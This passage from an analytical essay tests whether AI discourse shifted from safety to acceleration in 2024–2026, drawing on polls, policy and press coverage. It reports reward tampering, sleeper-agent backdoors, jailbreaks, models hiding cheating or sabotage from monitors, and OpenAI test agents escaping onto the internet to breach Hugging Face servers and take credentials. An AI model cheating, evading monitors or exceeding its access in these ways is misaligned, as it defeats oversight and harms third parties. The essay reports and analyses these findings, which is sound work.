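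Benaich and Chalmers seem to contradict themselves about Congress. On slide 155 they see "little prospect of bipartisan consensus" on broad federal regulation, but on slide 180 they call safety "a bipartisan issue" because both parties had signed up to an AI policy roadmap in May. Both statements can be true if members of Congress agreed that safety mattered but disagreed about what the law should require.

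Much of the rest of the evidence also shows governments outside the EU willing to pay for research and testing but reluctant to pass binding rules. This is consistent with the executive summary, which reports immediately after the vibe shift that governments "around the world" were building up their capacity in AI safety. Benaich and Chalmers did not claim that governments had stopped caring about safety, though a reader who remembered only the slogan might think so.

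Senate hearings provide a rough outside check on the report's claim. The subcommittee that questioned Altman in 2023 ran a series called "Oversight of AI". The list in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) begins with three hearings on rules, principles for regulation, and legislation, followed by one on the future of journalism. That may reflect a move from general dangers to specific problems, but four titles are too few to show a trend.

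### How large the risk was

A company can stop talking about a danger without reducing it, so evidence about the risk itself has to come from something other than what companies say. The report's main examples of such evidence are studies of biological misuse and of models that cheat in training.

On slide 201, Benaich and Chalmers report an OpenAI study that compared people using GPT-4 and the internet with people using the internet alone. OpenAI scored participants' performance on tasks related to creating a biological threat, using a 10-point scale. Access to GPT-4 raised experts' scores by 0.82 points and students' by 0.41. A study by the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, found that the language models of the time did not meaningfully change the risk of a biological attack compared with ordinary internet access.

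These results are mildly reassuring about the models tested. The gains were small, and the students, who presumably needed more help, gained half as much as the experts. But an average can hide a large benefit to a few people, and test scores don't measure the probability of an attack. The studies also couldn't refute Amodei's warning, which he gave in July 2023 about what AI might do in two or three years. By the time the deck came out, OpenAI had already rated o1 a "medium" biological risk, its first model to get that rating. o1 did much better than GPT-4o on questions about biological threats, though it was poor at coming up with ideas and couldn't automate laboratory-style tasks. Benaich and Chalmers therefore called the risk "uncertain", which is more cautious than the follow-up essay.

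The second example is an Anthropic experiment on reward tampering, in which a model changes the process that scores it instead of doing the task. The researchers trained models on a series of environments where cheating paid off, starting with flattery about politics and building up to more complex deception. Some models went on to forms of cheating that nobody had trained them in, including editing their own code. Benaich and Chalmers give the frequency of the most severe behaviour as 45 in 32,768 trials:

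45 ÷ 32,768 ≈ 0.14%, or about 1 in 730

The experiment shows that training a model to cheat in small ways can lead it to cheat in larger ones, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately encouraged the behaviour. Even a rate of 1 in 730 would mean thousands of cases for a system that gets millions of chances.

Other slides are harder to reconcile with the view that the research "isn't that scary". Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved safely at first and turned malicious later, and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Anthropic had planted the behaviour itself, so the result doesn't show how likely it is to arise on its own. Britain's safety institute found that leading models complied with harmful requests "under relatively simple attacks", not just convoluted ones, and outsiders broke one of OpenAI's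 new defences within hours. The deck's executive summary concludes that every proposed fix for such attacks had failed. AI may have done less harm in 2024 than people feared, but its safeguards were not reliable.

### How much attention the public paid

Counts of news stories could test whether the debate had cooled. A University of Nottingham blog post reports over 2,000 articles on AI and "existential risk" in a news database on 8 June 2023, nine days after the extinction statement. That count comes from the peak of the coverage, and testing for a shift would require repeating the search in 2024. Techdirt's *2024* (2024) also concluded that "AI panic" had peaked and then fallen that year. But the article is a polemic against "AI doomers", so its agreement with Benaich and Chalmers adds little evidence.

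Polls are more useful. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and it has repeated the question several times since:

| Date | People asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| March 2024 | 1,073 | 39% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |

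The two 2024 polls have a margin of error of about four points, so the ten-point fall over the whole period is probably real, but the last drop, from 39% to 36%, could be chance. YouGov (2023) already found slightly less concern in November 2023, three days after Altman's removal, than in April. The decline may well have begun before the supposed start of the backlash.

Not all of those who stopped being concerned were reassured. YouGov (2024) found that by March 2024 the share who were not very or not at all concerned had also dropped, from 47% to 44%. The share giving neither kind of answer had grown from 11% to 17%, so some people seem to have become less sure what to think.

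The polls support the claim that the debate had cooled, at least among the American public, but not the stronger claim that it had turned to acceleration. In its survey from the end of 2024, YouGov found that 68% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI. Even the cooling was temporary, since 43% were again concerned about extinction by June 2025 (YouGov, 2025).

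## How did commentators receive the claim, and did the shift last?

Early coverage of the 2024 edition mostly left out the claim that AI had moved from safety to acceleration, or repeated it without testing it. The shift went further in 2025, when several governments stopped talking about safety. Much of it reversed in 2026, after AI agents broke into another company's systems, but the leading labs have weakened some of their safety promises.

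### Reactions to the 2024 edition

Five days after the launch, Kahn (2024) reported three main findings in Fortune, in *OpenAI's lead over other AI companies has largely vanished*: OpenAI had lost its lead, the price of using AI was falling, and robotics was reviving. He did not mention the shift from safety to acceleration. He came closest when he noted that Benaich had correctly predicted limited progress on global governance. TIME had led its coverage of the previous edition with regulation, so the press may have been losing interest in safety too, but two articles in different magazines are very weak evidence for that.

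Kahn described the kind of commercial pressure that Benaich and Chalmers blamed for the shift, but he didn't connect it to what the companies were saying about risk. He thought prices were falling partly because companies with similar models had to compete on price, and gave the example of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose output had become 76% cheaper since February.

DeepLearning.AI's summary, *A Year of Contending Forces*, recast the claim. In this version, the "abstract threats" of 2023, such as AI taking over the world, gave way to practical concerns, such as protecting models from attack and stopping people from making fake pornographic images of others. That is a move from one kind of safety to another, which is quite different from a move to acceleration. The deck supports this reading at least as well as it supports the slogan, since Air Street Press called its section on safety research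 the longest the report had ever had. (The summary also names Hogarth as Benaich's co-author, when it should have named Chalmers.)

Matt Turck, an investor at the venture capital firm FirstMark, took up the claim first, in a podcast interview with Benaich. The topic fills about four minutes of the 50-minute conversation, according to FirstMark's episode notes, which describe a change from concern about existential risk to a "monetization race". That description is close to the deck's "Plz use my app" but narrower than acceleration, because a company can race to make money without wanting fewer rules.

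Neither of the claim's most likely critics, the blogger Zvi and the AI policy newsletter Transformer, appears to have published a reply to it. Zvi later criticised Altman's Senate testimony.

### Other accounts of the same change

The economist Tyler Cowen had announced much the same change five months before the report. He wrote in his Bloomberg column, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024), that "AI safetyism" had peaked, probably with the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. The Irish Times' reprint, *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024), opens with the prediction that people would remember May 2024 as the month the movement died. Cowen still expected safety work to continue, and thought its practical part was only now beginning "in earnest".

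Cowen cited what Congress and the AI companies had done, which partly fills a gap in the deck. A Senate working group under Chuck Schumer had proposed a lot of federal support for AI research and wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all released major upgrades that spring. But product launches were nothing new, and Cowen had opposed the pause from the start. His dates also don't fit the deck's story. If the safety movement peaked in March 2023, it was already declining when the heads of the labs signed the extinction statement and when OpenAI's board fired Altman, eight months after that peak.

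In *AI #65*, Zvi called Cowen's claim "rather bold" and thought its timing could hardly have been worse. Leike had resigned from OpenAI that same month, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post got 6.1 million views, so the safety movement could still attract attention. The post is also some of the best evidence for what Benaich and Chalmers said about OpenAI, because Leike had led safety work there.

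At the end of 2024, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt blamed the backlash on people who had warned of doom. Her Techdirt article lists proposals she considers extreme, including a 20-year pause and a ban on open models trained with more than 10^23 computing operations, a limit that Meta's Llama 2 had already passed. She argues that frightening forecasts persuaded people to adopt strict rules that they then regretted. Her best example is Gabriele Mazzini, the EU AI Act's lead author, who said that its reach had ended up too broad.

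This nearly contradicts Air Street Press's follow-up essay, which argued that the debate had cooled partly because safety advocates got much of what they wanted. Both could be true of different demands, since advocates won government testing but lost on bans. However, Weiss-Blatt doesn't show that the extreme proposals made advocates lose support, and neither she nor Cowen was neutral.

### How the shift deepened in 2025

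Kraus (2025) also described the shift in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, but he regretted it, while Weiss-Blatt and Cowen had welcomed it. He had worked at the Center for AI Policy, one of the groups Weiss-Blatt attacks. Their agreement that the shift happened is some evidence that it did, since they disagree about whether it was good.

The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 was the clearest sign that the shift had reached governments. As France had planned, the summit concentrated on economic opportunity. JD Vance, by then US vice president, criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain both refused to sign the closing statement. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* also describes policymakers moving away from existential risk in Paris. A few months later, the G7 issued a statement on AI and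 prosperity that, by Kraus's count, does not contain the word "safety". The G7's 2023 code of conduct had covered tests for biological threats and for models that copy themselves.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped its promise to study bias. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a new task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation. In its launch letter for the 2025 edition, Air Street Press reported that both countries had turned "safety" into "security", but the new American name doesn't include "security". Air Street Press also said that the international network of safety institutes "has collapsed". That seems too strong, because Kraus found that several institutes were still testing for AI threats together, and the British and Canadian institutes had recently signed an agreement.

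Kraus attributes much of the retreat to Donald Trump's return to office, but notes that France changed its position earlier. France had proposed extending the EU AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In between, ChatGPT had come out and the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, a former French digital minister, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral". This is good evidence for the commercial explanation of the shift, because France changed its policy when it had a company to protect, a year before Trump's election.

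Spending on safety also remained small. Air Street Press reported that 11 major American safety organisations would spend $133 million in 2025, "less than frontier labs burn in a day". That comparison holds only if the labs together spend more than about $49 billion a year. The $133 million presumably excludes the labs' own safety teams, so it shows how little money independent groups had but doesn't measure worldwide spending on safety.

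Researchers were finding more reasons to worry about AI while governments were losing interest in safety. *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025) covered experiments in which models behaved well only under supervision. In another study, researchers could catch a model cheating by reading its written reasoning, but training the model to satisfy such a monitor could teach it to hide the cheating.

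### How it reversed in 2026

The debate was still quiet in early spring 2026. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a 24 March podcast episode from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, said in its introduction that people had begun using AI to plan birthday parties and had "just stopped talking about the end of the world".

The US government moved first, in June, when Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to expand their oversight of advanced AI, mainly because of fears about cybersecurity. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the government would ask for access to advanced models a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The same month, an export directive barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States, and Anthropic had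 to suspend both models for all users until 1 July. The two measures had little to do with the risk of human extinction, but they were unusual for an administration that had attacked AI regulation.

In July, OpenAI was testing agents for hacking ability, with some safeguards reduced, when they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets belonging to OpenAI. In the 2026 edition, Benaich cites an analysis by the research groups METR and Redwood, which found that about 700 agents joined the attack after OpenAI accidentally gave them impossible tasks.

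OpenAI had missed several chances to stop this. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on duty let the test continue. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, a risk that Anthropic's reward-tampering experiment had pointed to in 2024. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

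OpenAI paused some of its work on training frontier models and delayed the release of its next model, Astra. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Hugging Face had trouble investigating the attack because the safeguards on commercial models blocked requests that contained the attackers' code. It used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

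More than 1,100 lab employees, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, then signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, a request that lab leaders had not made in 2023. Amodei also called for slower progress and for international coordination to achieve it. Benaich notes that the lab leaders disagree about outside evaluation and how much each company should decide for itself.

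The public noticed in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post passed 100 million views within days, about 16 times as many as Leike's. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the argument was not obviously new, and suggests that anger about data centres had made the audience receptive. In one poll, 64% of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. He also describes how repetition can make a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true. The size of the reaction is therefore weak evidence of the size of the risk. Support from Coxon's colleagues is more informative. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said that the company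 had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

Politicians from both parties responded. Ted Cruz, who in 2025 had invited Altman to condemn prior approval of AI models, called the risk "scary as hell". Reason magazine reported in November that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law.

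On 29 September, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) confirms. Benaich presents the order as a sign that superintelligence had moved from an industry ambition into government. However, Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, explains that the new term has the same legal definition as the old one. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the order as an attempt to rebrand AI "amid calls to rein in its development". Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that the order followed a White House summit at which technology executives signed a separate accord. Trump praised that accord as "morally binding" self-regulation.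 The renaming has no bearing on whether the shift lasted, though if anything the episode fits with acceleration.

In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on AI, but mostly on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that AI decided few races, apart from some local ones. It also reported that campaign groups favouring safety did well and the industry's did badly, which made strong legislation much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it.

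Al Jazeera reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called the same month for countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year. Such a framework would go well beyond the voluntary promises of 2023, but so far Guterres has only requested it.

The strongest evidence that the shift was not fully reversed comes from the labs' own commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* covers a July 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, whose seven reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. The institute organised the 2023 pause letter and its reviewers share its concerns, so the grades may be harsh. The finding about the promises depends less on the reviewers' opinions,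 because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones. OpenAI did pause some work after the breach had done its damage, but the original promises were meant to stop work before any damage happened.

### Which arguments of 2024 events overtook

The follow-up essay's claim that AI agents were too brittle for the most sophisticated kinds of misuse is the one that has most clearly become outdated. It was reasonable at the time, when agents rarely excelled at day-long tasks, but less than two years later agents were taking over parts of a real company's network.

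The Hugging Face breach was an accident, so it is evidence of what agents can do, not of deliberate misuse. For evidence of misuse, Benaich cites a threat report Anthropic published in September 2026, which documents people using Claude for malware and surveillance. A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude as a software team to write weapons guidance software, and test-fired a rocket. The test seems to have failed, and Anthropic found no evidence that the group had a working weapon. Even so, agents that can do this much of the work are no longer "too brittle."

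The essay's argument that alarming research results depended on artificial conditions has also held up poorly, since agents in OpenAI's artificial tests broke into real servers. Some newer laboratory results are both alarming and reassuring. In sabotage tests, GPT-6 Astra hid harmful side tasks better than earlier models when monitors could read only its reasoning, but it almost never succeeded when they could also see its actions.

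The commercial explanation is worth keeping but needs revising. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late summer, and in the same months their staff began warning of disaster again, so selling products evidently doesn't stop employees from talking about extinction. But Air Street Press had tied the labs' caution about regulation to unproven business models, and companies with this much revenue are in a better position to ask for rules.

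Its doubts about AI's contribution to biological weapons are harder to settle. Kraus notes that Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in 2025 because of concerns about biological threats, but this precaution doesn't show that anyone has used AI to make such a weapon.
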